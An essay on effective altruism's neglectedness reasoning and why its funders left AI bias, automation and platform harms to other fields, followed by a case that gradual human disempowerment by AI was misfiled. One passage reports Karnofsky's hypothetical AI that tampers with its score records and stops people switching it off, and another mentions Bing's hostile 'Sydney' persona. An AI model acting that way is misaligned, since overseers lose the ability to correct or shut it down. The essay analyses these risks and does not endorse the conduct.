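# Neglectedness reasoning and why effective altruists left AI fairness, automation and platform issues to others

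## How effective altruists rank problems, and the AI harms at issue

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, with associated funders, that tries to find where extra money or work does the most good. Its members pick problems before they pick projects, and one thing they look for is neglectedness, meaning how few resources other people already put into a problem. Scholars, lawyers and regulators already work on some harms of AI and related software (biased decisions, jobs lost to automation, and the market power of online platforms). A funder looking for neglected problems therefore has a reason to go elsewhere, and EA funders mostly did. Was it a good reason? And did the same reasoning lead them to pass over the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture, which hardly anyone was working on?

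### Who does the ranking

The most important funder here is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and has funded AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Other donors came later and gave over $100 million through the organization in 2024. So when its staff decide that a cause is too crowded, a good deal of money goes to other causes.

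80,000 Hours gives career advice, so it influences where people work more than where money goes. Its staff have tried for more than 15 years to work out which problems a person should spend a career on. Their current list, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, has three problems nearly tied at the top: loss of control of advanced AI systems, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. The organization tells readers that AI is the key thing to focus on now, "though not the risks people most often discuss."

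The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion board where staff of these organizations, independent researchers and volunteers post essays and critique them in the comments. Much of the criticism of the ranking method appears there, mostly from people who share the method's aims but think it goes wrong in the details.

### Three ratios that multiply

The method goes by the name ITN framework, for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Open Philanthropy created it. 80,000 Hours then made it quantitative with help from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that has since closed, and renamed importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity that a donor or worker actually wants to know, which is the good done by one more dollar or one more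 person. Nobody can estimate that directly for something like pandemic prevention. So 80,000 Hours splits it into ratios that people can at least guess at:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage solved
- Solvability = percentage solved ÷ percentage growth in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage growth in resources ÷ one more dollar or person

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel. The percentage of the problem solved sits at the bottom of the first ratio and the top of the second; the growth in resources sits at the bottom of the second and the top of the third. What remains is:

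Scale × Solvability × Neglectedness = good done ÷ one more dollar or person

In words, scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that would go away if people doubled the effort they put into it. Neglectedness looks like the odd one out, but it is simple arithmetic: one dollar on top of $100 is a 1 percent increase, and one dollar on top of $1 million is a ten-thousandth of a percent. It is just the current budget turned upside down. (It follows that a problem with a budget of zero would have infinite neglectedness. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that somebody, somewhere, already puts at least $1 million into any problem, unless a thorough search turns up less.)

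Because the figures vary so much between problems, 80,000 Hours converts them to scores on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times more and the user adds the scores instead of multiplying. Neglectedness scores run from 0, for a problem with $100 billion of direct yearly spending, to 12, for one with $100,000 or less. Solvability scores run only from 0 to 8. Current spending can therefore separate two problems by a factor of a million, and solvability by a factor of ten thousand. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of 4 points in the total as grounds for reasonable confidence that one problem beats another. A hundredfold difference in spending produces that gap even if the problems score the same on the other two factors, so the result can depend heavily on how one counts the money.

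When money and staff give different scores for neglectedness, 80,000 Hours' rule is to use the lower score, since that measure will capture most of the resources. The organization estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and lists annual spending on it as $1 billion. The headcount gives a score of 6 and the spending a score of 4, so under this rule its top-ranked problem gets a 4.

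When 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness, it usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by groups that intend to solve the problem. In its example, few institutes study how to prevent ageing, but a great deal of ordinary biomedical research helps them unintentionally. 80,000 Hours accounts for this indirect effort under solvability instead, reasoning that outsiders will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

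Coefficient Giving draws the line somewhere else. It defines neglectedness as the amount of *philanthropic* resources that a cause already attracts. Its showpiece is lead poisoning, which it links to about a million deaths a year and which drew $10–15 million a year from philanthropists before it set up a fund of its own. For lead the choice of definition may not matter much. For a harm on which governments and universities spend heavily and foundations spend little, it matters a great deal, because 80,000 Hours would score that harm as crowded and Coefficient Giving could still call it neglected. (The score also moves with the borders one draws around a problem, which 80,000 Hours admits.)

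### Why the next dollar does less in a crowded field

Other people's spending on a problem gives a donor reason to look elsewhere because of diminishing returns. People who work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving less effective ones for those who come later. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunization of children, which works extremely well. Governments and large foundations, including the Gates Foundation, already pursue it hard, so a new donor is less likely to find an excellent opportunity there. Neglectedness is a guide to marginal value, the good done by one more dollar, which can be small even in a field where past spending has done enormous good on average.

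How fast do returns fall? The usual assumption in EA is that they are logarithmic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, writes the rule as follows, with B for the total benefit from a field and R for the resources that have gone into it:

B = k × log(R) + constant

The slope of that curve is proportional to 1/R. With ten times the resources, the next dollar produces a tenth of the benefit, and each doubling of resources adds the same amount of progress.

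The argument for the logarithmic rule treats a research field as a collection of separate problems. Some are thousands of times harder than others, and there are valuable problems among both the easy and the hard ones. Suppose about as many problems cost around $1 million each as cost around $10 million each. Solving the second group takes ten times the money and does roughly the same amount of good. If this pattern continues up the scale, each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly the same benefit, so total benefit grows with the logarithm of spending. Cotton-Barratt tested the rule in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, and researchers who know nothing about difficulty and so work on all the problems at once. The rule predicts that the return on further effort after 1,000 units will be a fifth of the return after 200. In the model,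 it was about a quarter. The fit was worse between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where the rule predicts that returns will halve but they fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, so that the field was further from running out, they fell by a factor of 1.9.

Real fields give some support too. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise in a straight line, and Cotton-Barratt points to American drug approvals, which have risen roughly linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially. He grants that other causes may be at work there. He also expects the rule to fail near the start and the end of a field, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. With square-root returns, a field with a hundred times the resources has a tenth of the marginal value, where the logarithmic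 rule would give a hundredth. So for a field only a few years old, a count of resources may be a much weaker guide than the framework implies. (Some problems may not show diminishing returns at all, and critics of the framework make a good deal of this.)

Under the logarithmic rule, if doubling the effort would solve the same share of two problems, the ITN formula makes the value of the next dollar spent on each proportional to the problem's scale divided by the resources already devoted to it. The example below uses invented numbers.

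| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 200 units |
| Yearly spending now | $100 million | $2 million |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 10% | 10% |
| Good done by that doubling | 100 units | 20 units |
| Good done per extra $1 million | 1 unit | 10 units |

Problem A is five times bigger, and an extra million still does ten times more good in B. The three ratios give the same answer. For B, scale is 2 units per percentage point solved, solvability is a tenth of a percentage point for each 1 percent increase in resources, and $1 million is a 50 percent increase in resources; 2 × 0.1 × 50 = 10. (The last row is an average over the whole doubling. The very first dollars do about 1.44 times better than that, but in both problems, so the ranking stands.)

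B's advantage disappears once its yearly spending reaches $20 million, because scale divided by resources is then the same for both problems. A could also match B at today's budgets if it were much more solvable, but one doubling of spending would have to solve A completely.

The weak spot in the example is the 10 percent for B. I assumed that figure, but in practice someone has to guess it, and the low spending on B may itself be a clue. 80,000 Hours says neglectedness is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. Ageing has few researchers partly because many scientists think it very hard to slow, which is a fairly good reason to stay away. A bad reason would be that most people don't care about those who suffer from the problem. 80,000 Hours puts future generations in that group, since they cannot vote or buy anything. Spending figures alone can't show why a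 problem is neglected, so one has to know something about the problem itself.

### The harms at issue

"Present-day harms" here means three kinds of harm that people already suffer and that EA funders largely left to other fields. An invented but ordinary example illustrates each.

Algorithmic harms are the damage that automated decisions do when they are biased or wrong. For example, an employer trains a program on records of its past hires, most of them men, and uses it to sort applications. The program scores women lower than equally qualified men, and the women never learn why they were rejected.

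Automation can put people out of work. For example, an insurer might buy software that settles routine claims and lay off thirty of its forty claims clerks. Those thirty would then look for work in a town where the other insurers are buying the same software.

The third kind comes from the economics of online platforms, where a company stands between two groups who need each other and can set terms for both. Suppose most shoppers in a country use one online marketplace. Its owner raises the commission it takes from sellers and ranks its own goods above theirs in the search results. Sellers can leave, but they would lose access to most of the country's shoppers if they did.

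Structural disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, caused by many separate decisions to rely on AI. It can happen without a revolt by AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, so the loss could become permanent once they no longer need it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) places their account in a new class of gradual scenarios, distinct from older ones in which AI systems seize control quickly.

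## The case for leaving algorithmic harms, automation and platforms to other fields

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization at the time, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* how it chose among those risks. His post is the natural place to start a defense of leaving present-day harms to other fields, though it discusses automation but not biased decisions or online marketplaces. It was mostly other people who extended the reasoning to those.

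### Misuse, accidents and everything else

Karnofsky's main concern was transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that someone would develop it within 20 years, and he grouped its dangers by how they would cause harm.

Misuse means doing harm on purpose. He had in mind authoritarians or terrorists getting hold of an enormously powerful technology that AI had helped develop, and he called the potential damage "nearly limitless."

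In an accident, an AI system causes harm that nobody intended by pursuing the goal its designers gave it in a way they did not foresee. His example starts with a program that learns to play Atari games by maximizing its score. A far more capable system operating in the real world might find that the surest way to get a high score is to tamper with whatever records the score, and then to stop anyone from switching the system off. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the system might not try this until it was capable enough to succeed.

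He put everything else under "other risks," which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular accident or malicious actor. His example was the automation of driving and factory work, which he thought might turn out very well but might also worsen inequality and leave many people with poorer job prospects.

Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely to focus" on risks from widespread use, and Karnofsky gave three reasons. Such harms would probably develop gradually, with opportunities to respond along the way. They were also less extreme, in particular less likely to amount to a global catastrophe, and "somewhat less neglected than the other risks."

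The point about gradual change is really about when to spend. If insurers replace their claims clerks over fifteen years, then unions, economists and governments can watch it happen, and whoever spends money in year five will know better where to aim it than someone who spent it before the first layoff. With the score-tampering system there may be no year five. People have to do the preparatory work before they can see the problem. (That slow changes leave time to respond is an assumption, and for a slow loss of human influence it may be a bad one.)

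Karnofsky wanted to distinguish between lower-stakes, higher-stakes and highest-stakes risks, and expected to focus on the highest, which he thought were misuse and accidents involving transformative AI. He also considered neglectedness and tractability, but after the stakes.

Karnofsky's claim about neglectedness was surprisingly mild. He qualified it with "somewhat" and gave no count of the people or money already devoted to automation. His comparison relied more on how little was being done about catastrophic risks than on how much was being done about automation. A few organizations worked on catastrophic risks, most with ties to EA. Elon Musk had funded most of one grant program but had since turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

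Karnofsky treated this judgement as provisional, writing that it "could easily change depending on what we learn" and on what opportunities came up. Elsewhere in the post he listed self-driving cars, new kinds of surveillance, robots in war and policing, and the economic effects of automation as developments that could matter a great deal even if AI never became transformative. Open Philanthropy was interested in them, and he counted the chance to help with them as a possible benefit of the program, but he thought most of the importance lay in transformative AI.

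Nine years later, in 2025, Alexander Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, and his colleague Emily Oehlsen described its strategy in a series of essays. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, they write that its focus on the highest-stakes risks of transformative AI "hasn't changed since our early days."

### The same reasoning among researchers

The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum is blunter, and it does cover algorithmic bias. One commenter put AI bias in a large category of bad things that somebody should work on, but that get plenty of coverage outside EA and don't seem especially compelling for such a small community. The commenter said big technology firms and media companies already gave bias a lot of attention, at least compared with long-term safety, and asked whether anyone had even a rough estimate showing that bias was big and tractable enough to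 deserve a closer look.

Another commenter called research on unemployment, bias, fairness and misinformation highly valuable, but expected these problems to be less neglected than existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss of humanity's future) because they are visible and immediate. Existential risk also seemed far more important to the commenter, partly because of longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority.

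Neither of them counted anything. Visibility is a reasonable first guess at how much effort a problem attracts, but it probably works better for some of these problems than for others. The Forum's topic page *Near-term AI ethics* covers moral questions about AI that society faces already or will face very soon, and its examples include data privacy, algorithmic bias, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. One could easily think that bias gets plenty of attention and autonomous weapons do not.

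In *Donating against Short Term AI risks*, Jan-Willem (2020) passed on a question from someone who feared that social media algorithms were destabilizing democracies, and asked whether EA neglected the problem. The worry was more about the algorithms' effect on politics than about their owners' market power. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered that EA did neglect the problem and was right to. He called it "a very important, tractable, and neglected issue," though less important and less neglected than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

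Kokotajlo's answer shows the logic better than the comments about bias do. A problem can pass all three tests of the ITN framework and still go unfunded, because funders compare it with the next best use of their money. Harm from social media algorithms looked neglected to him compared with most hot-button political topics, but not compared with alignment.

Some people on the Forum gave a reason to leave automation aside that doesn't depend on how many others work on it. They argued that AI able to replace people in nearly every job would be so advanced that survival would be the first worry, and that if people solved alignment well enough to survive, they would probably have solved mass unemployment along the way. The first claim seems right, or at least 80,000 Hours agrees with it. The organization thinks AI could bring far stranger changes than the job loss many people think of first,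 and that these could come while mass unemployment is still a distant danger. The second claim is weaker, because an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants may leave everyone else without an income. 80,000 Hours also warns that people could use well-aligned AI to concentrate power, so solving alignment would not be enough to make humanity safe.

### The argument in premises

Put together from these sources, the case for leaving present-day harms to others goes roughly like this:

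1. A funder has limited money, and limited staff time to spend it well, so whatever goes to one problem is lost to another.
2. Returns diminish. The more people already work on a problem, the less good the next dollar does there, other things being equal.
3. Algorithmic harms, automation and platform economics already have large fields of scholars, regulators and advocates. Catastrophic risks from AI have a small one.
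4. The worst outcomes from advanced AI would do far more damage than present-day harms, even after a discount for the chance that they never happen.
5. Extra work on those outcomes can make them less likely.
6. So the next dollar does more good if it goes to catastrophic risks.

Premise 1 was especially important in 2016 because Open Philanthropy was limited more by senior staff time than by money. Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants in AI, meaning grants that staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and he expected the groundwork to take a great deal of their time. Adding labor markets to the program would have taken more time from the same few people.

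Premises 2 to 5 combine in a way that one can write down. Under the logarithmic rule for returns, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to S × d ÷ R, where S is the scale of the problem, d the share of it that a doubling of effort would solve, and R the resources it already has. For a catastrophic risk, S is the damage multiplied by the probability that it happens. Let the subscript c stand for the catastrophic risk and p for the present-day harm. The next dollar does more good on the catastrophic risk whenever

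S_c ÷ S_p > (R_c ÷ R_p) × (d_p ÷ d_c)

Suppose the field working on the present-day harm has ten times the resources, so the first ratio on the right is a tenth. Suppose also that doubling the effort would solve 10 percent of the present-day harm but only 1 percent of the catastrophic risk, because nobody is sure what works, so the second ratio is 10. The right-hand side is then 1, and the catastrophic risk is the better choice if its expected damage is greater at all. If the two fields were the same size, its expected damage would have to be more than ten times greater. A tenfold gap in resources therefore lets the funder be wrong about the stakes by a factor of ten and still pick the right problem.

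Karnofsky thought the stakes of transformative AI were high enough to more than make up for there being perhaps only a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years." He was comparing it with Open Philanthropy's work on American policy, but the same reasoning would apply to a comparison with a program on hiring software.

Much of the literature appeals here to the interests of future generations. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everybody. For people alive now, the second is about 1 percent worse, but it also prevents everyone who would have lived later from existing. The organization estimates that loss at a million generations, using admittedly oversimplified figures of one generation a century for 100 million years. A reader who gives those future people no weight can reject this part of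 the case.

But the case doesn't depend on them. 80,000 Hours also calculates that cutting a risk to everyone's life by 1 percent is worth about 80 million lives among people alive today. The figure is right if "1 percent" means a full percentage point, say from 5 percent to 4 percent. Reducing a 5 percent risk by one hundredth would save 4 million lives in expectation, still an enormous number. These figures leave out how much money it would take to reduce the risk by that amount, or whether money would reduce it at all.

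The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5, and Karnofsky knew it. Tractability had long been his "biggest reservation" about AI risk. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and work on a technology nobody yet understood "could easily be futile." Two things had reassured him. Researchers had identified technical problems they could work on immediately, such as how to design a learning system that won't tamper with its own reward. And even if the early research led nowhere, funding it would bring more capable people into the field by the time they were needed.

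Later events have supported his argument on timing. Berger and Oehlsen recall that a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 felt like a very bold estimate in 2016, and say that some of the organization's early views now look accurate or even conservative. The worry that the work would come decades too early is now much less persuasive. However, faster progress in AI does not show whether the work reduces the risk.

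The small field in premise 3 has also grown since 2016, which could weaken the argument if the growth is large enough. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. It also claims that the organization can usually point outside donors to AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last grants its main funder makes, partly because some good opportunities fall outside that funder's scope. An appeal for donors is likely to be optimistic about what new money can do, but a gap of that size would remain substantial even if it were somewhat exaggerated. Premise 3 also depends on the size of the fairness, labor and platform research fields, which the comparison with climate doesn't measure.

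### Who else would do it

An argument from neglectedness is stronger if it explains why others will keep doing too little, rather than only counting what they spend now. Open Philanthropy's later essays try to give this explanation. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen expect the median outcome of AI progress to be good, probably very good. They still put most of their AI effort into the worst cases because they think companies and governments systematically underinvest in preventing them.

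Part of the explanation is that preventing a catastrophe is a public good, because everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing for it. If a company spends $50 million to keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model, and this prevents a disaster, billions of people and all of the company's rivals benefit, but the company cannot charge them for it. The company will therefore tend to spend less than the protection is worth to the world.

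Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a product to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Berger and Oehlsen report that many current and former employees of leading AI companies describe a "regretful racing" dynamic, in which people would rather move more carefully but believe others will press ahead regardless. They also say governments have been slow to respond. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* warns that far too few people work on AI's existential risks, and that existing incentives don't necessarily favor dealing with them.

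Companies sometimes have better reasons to deal with present-day harms. An employer whose hiring software rejects qualified women may face a lawsuit and bad press, and it loses good employees. A maker of self-driving cars pays for its crashes in court and in lost sales. But other firms profit from the harm itself, as when the owner of a dominant marketplace raises its commission or an insurer saves money by laying off clerks. Some people on the Forum who are otherwise doubtful about near-term AI work make an exception for the systems that recommend posts and videos, because so many people use them and the companies have little reason to fix them.

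Elsewhere in their essay, Berger and Oehlsen make a more useful point, that global and unprecedented risks lack "a large natural market or democratic constituency." Present-day harms usually have at least the constituency. The thirty laid-off claims clerks and the sellers who pay the higher commission can vote. They know they have been harmed and whom to blame, and they can complain to a union, a regulator or a newspaper. The woman whom the software rejected is less able to do this, since she may never learn why it did. Nobody has yet been the victim of an AI catastrophe, and the future people who would lose most from one can't complain. This doesn't prove that the clerks will get help, but it gives a reason to expect that someone other than a foundation will try.

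Another argument rests on comparative advantage, the economists' idea that each party should do the work where it gives up least by not doing something else. A foundation might be good at funding research on competition law, but if universities and governments can fund that research equally well and hardly anyone else will fund work on alignment, the foundation should fund alignment. Karnofsky thought Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to do this. It knew the EA researchers who had spent the most time on the risks, and it was getting to know mainstream AI researchers. In the months before the post, staff had requested 35 conversations with people in the field and held 25. He also considered philanthropy well suited to giving slow, steady support to a field that might not produce results for decades. A lawsuit over hiring software already has plaintiffs and may be over in a few years,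 so it has less need of such long-term support.

Berger and Oehlsen add that Open Philanthropy is "very small relative to the overall space of AI funding, research, and policy." They don't explain why that favors focusing on worst cases. Presumably they think a small funder cannot steer all of AI and does better to concentrate on what the large players leave out.

### How much the position claims

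The argument is about where one kind of funder should spend its next dollar, so it is compatible with believing that present-day harms are important and that some people should work on them. Premise 3 depends on other people continuing that work. If every labor economist and competition lawyer moved to AI alignment, the same reasoning would begin to favor moving them back. People on the Forum have had to insist on the difference between a problem EA should leave to others and one that doesn't matter. When a post seemed to dismiss AI bias, one reader agreed that bias might not be something for EA to focus on but firmly rejected the idea that it wasn't a problem.

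The argument also doesn't settle what each individual should work on. 80,000 Hours writes that even people who accept its whole ranking shouldn't all work on the top problem, because a person's skills and opportunities matter too. It would rather see someone take an amazing opportunity on a second-tier issue than a mediocre one on a top issue, and it sees no sense in a great economist dropping everything to become a biologist. An economist with a good research program on automation could accept all six premises and continue that research.

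The case also allows for some exploratory work. In the thread on social media algorithms, Kokotajlo thought a couple of EA researchers should seriously investigate the danger. He granted that such harms leave society less able to handle catastrophic risks. He expected an investigation to confirm his ranking, but he gave it "a decent chance" of changing his mind, in which case he would recommend that more people switch from AI risk to these harms.

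However, some people who hold this position have made claims it doesn't require. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI systems "currently pose few risks and do significant good." Someone could reject that judgement about the seriousness of present-day harms and still accept all six premises. Berger and Oehlsen go further on policy. They want regulation to be proportionate, often find proposals aimed at smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive," and are typically skeptical of rules they don't expect to reduce worst-case risks. They may be right about particular bills, but regulation is one of the main tools of the fields EA left these harms to, so a funder that doubts it isn't simply leaving the work to specialists.

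The ranking is also supposed to change as resources move. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that EA should now expand well beyond traditional AI safety into areas such as AI persuasion and the concentration of power in human hands, because few people work on them.

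## The case that structural disempowerment was filed with the wrong problems

Suppose the insurer that laid off thirty of its forty claims clerks kept paying them their full salaries for life. They would lose no income, which would remove most of what people usually fear from automation, but the clerks would still lose some power. Forty clerks can stop an insurer from settling claims by walking out, so the insurer has to listen when they complain about hours or pensions. If the remaining ten walk out while the software keeps running, they are only a nuisance. This hardly matters in one town, but if nearly everyone lost that kind of leverage within a few decades, it might matter more than anything else about automation. A funder's good reasons for leaving the problem of lost income to others might not apply to the loss of leverage.

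### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures do roughly what people want. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thinking, so an institution that fails people badly enough tends to stop working. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

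The economy is the clearest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor, a share that has barely changed in over a century. So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas don't have to care about the customer to supply it. They do it mainly out of self-interest, because she has money, and she has money mainly because someone pays for her work. If she loses her wage and nothing replaces it, they have no reason to make her coffee.

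Earlier machines didn't break this link, because they took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI might learn to do that part too, and then most of the other thinking that people get paid for. Wages would then become a smaller share of the economy. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, household spending would also become a smaller share, and ordinary people would have less say over what the economy produces.

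Competition drives the handover to AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Companies can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, run it all night, and avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with human staff. A manager who sees where this leads can refuse to take part, but may lose business to a less scrupulous rival. Kulveit and colleagues describe a subtler pressure, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once a job looks likely to be automated, students stop training for it and employers stop paying for training. The supply of skilled people shrinks before the software is ready, which makes the software more attractive.

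The early stages could feel like prosperity. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of influence falls. Absolute disempowerment is worse: people can no longer meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper includes a simple model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that watched only wages would get good news until quite late. (The model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time, so it illustrates the danger without showing how likely it is.)

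A similar argument applies to culture. Ideas, habits and art used to depend on people to survive and spread. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them, which roughly limited how harmful a belief could become. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material, an idea could spread whether or not it is good for people. The paper's example is "Sydney," a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which now reproduce the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This is rather thin evidence, because Sydney did little harm and people did much of the spreading.

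States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and comply voluntarily with the law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed governments to become more inclusive. It also limits what a government can do to its citizens, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can decline to apply a cruel rule. AI could weaken all these forms of dependence at once. Tax revenue would come from the profits of AI companies instead of wages, and automated surveillance could help a government prevent protests. Governments also compete, so a country that keeps more people in its army and civil service may fall behind one that keeps fewer.

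### How a loss in one system reaches the others

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that existing checks and balances would let voters tax AI companies and share out the money if the economy stopped serving people. The economy, the state and culture influence one another whether or not that influence helps people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to promote favorable laws and attitudes to smoking, and a company that profits from replacing workers could do the same.

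Their more interesting point is that a repair in one place can shift the load onto another. Suppose the government does tax the AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Citizens no longer depend on employers, but now they depend on the state, which has meanwhile stopped depending on their taxes. The payments solve the income problem. But they also give the state economic leverage over its citizens when it has less reason than before to please them. (Pensioners in many democracies live largely on state payments and still have plenty of political influence, so dependence alone doesn't make people powerless. They do, however, vote in countries that still need the work and taxes of everyone else.)

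The same incentives also act on all the systems at once. AI companies have reason to resist regulation, governments have reason to race, and individuals have reason to want an AI companion or adviser. So there may be no healthy system left to correct the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough. They think the result could be permanent and even lead to human extinction.

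This is an argument about incentives. Nobody has observed the whole process, and each step could fail, most obviously if people notice in time and respond. But if every step happens, the harm should be classed with the highest-stakes risks.

### Why it looks like problems that already have a field

The paper's three domains correspond fairly well to the three kinds of present-day harm. Automation belongs to the economy, and platforms shape culture. Algorithmic decisions matter to the state when a government agency makes them, such as when a program decides who gets a disability benefit. The same companies and software may be involved in both the present harm and the slow loss of influence, so it's easy to see why someone would group the two together.

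One way to separate them is to imagine that someone solves the present-day harm completely, and then look at what remains.

| Domain | Present-day harm | If someone solved it completely | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Software replaces the claims clerks | Every clerk keeps a full income for life | Neither the insurer nor the state needs their work, so they have less to bargain with |
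| Culture | A dominant marketplace overcharges sellers and favors its own goods | It charges a fair commission and ranks goods honestly | An automated ranking still decides much of what a country sees and buys |
| State | A benefits program wrongly rejects some groups more often | It makes the same quality of decision for everyone | No official remains who could refuse an unjust order or warn the public |

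The benefits program is probably the clearest example. A researcher on algorithmic bias might spend years making it fair, and that would be well worth doing. But even a perfectly fair program can carry out a cruel policy that officials might refuse to enforce on grounds of conscience, and it can do so for less money.

The match is imperfect. Kulveit and colleagues discuss hiring software as part of the economy, where it is one of many business decisions that pass to machines. They have little to say about marketplace commissions, and mention monopoly mainly in a note on how real markets fall short of the ideal. What connects platforms to their account is the power to select what people see. They point out that human creators already cater to the "tastes" of recommendation algorithms on social media, and they expect creators to write for AI audiences too as those grow. So a study of whether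 a marketplace overcharges its sellers could be excellent and barely touch on disempowerment. (How far the existing fields do reach is a separate question, and the answer probably differs between them.)

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the plainest version of the labor argument. It says that powerful organizations, such as states and corporations, care about ordinary people because people produce profits and taxes, and because they can threaten the organization's hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies have offered programmers stock options and free laundry because programmers were hard to replace. AI that can do people's work weakens the first reason directly, and it may weaken the second by making revolt easier to detect and suppress.

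*The Intelligence Curse* predicts a "pyramid replacement" inside companies that begins with a freeze on entry-level hiring and moves upward through layoffs. At first this would look like the jobs problem that labor economists already study. But after the layoffs, governments and companies would no longer get a return on investing in people.

Drago and Laine illustrate what that could look like with rentier states, which live largely on income from a natural resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and bad government are major causes of that poverty, but Drago and Laine think incentives matter too, because a ruler who can sell minerals has little financial reason to educate a miner's children.

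Drago and Laine apply this to a common reassurance about automation, that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Teaching is the usual example, and parents may well prefer a human teacher, but they answer that someone still has to pay that teacher. The state funds schools partly because educated people become productive taxpayers, and parents can only pay for schooling themselves if they have an income.

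They also suggest a warning sign that anyone could check, which is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and on firms that use AI in place of workers. If that share in ordinary economies became similar to oil's share in Norway (about 30 percent, by their figures) or Saudi Arabia (about 75 percent), they would take it as a sign that the curse has arrived. For comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022.

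Norway counts against Drago and Laine's comparison, because it found oil and is still rich, democratic and consistently among the happiest countries. They cite research which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already relatively democratic avoided this. Many of the countries likely to adopt AI first are already democracies. Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well run as Norway was when it found oil, and that global freedom has declined for 19 years in a row.

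Even autocracies vary in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000. But between 1971 and 2010, early deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report these figures, attribute the difference largely to credible threats of revolt, which can push rulers into building welfare states. Drago and Laine accept this history but are not much reassured by it, because a ruler who gives in to a threat can take everything back when the threat passes, and a government with advanced AI might see nearly every threat coming.

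Some economic theory also complicates the word "curse." In the formal model in *A curse on leisure?*, income from natural resources can crowd out private production while people consume more and are better off. So producing less needn't be bad for people, and it might be wonderful if they keep enough influence to secure their share of the income. But the intelligence curse puts that influence in doubt.

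AI could leave people worse off than oil does. An oil state still needs workers to run the pumps and soldiers to guard them, but AI might replace both. Because AI doesn't run out as oil eventually does, a government that relies on it would also have one less reason to educate its people for something else.

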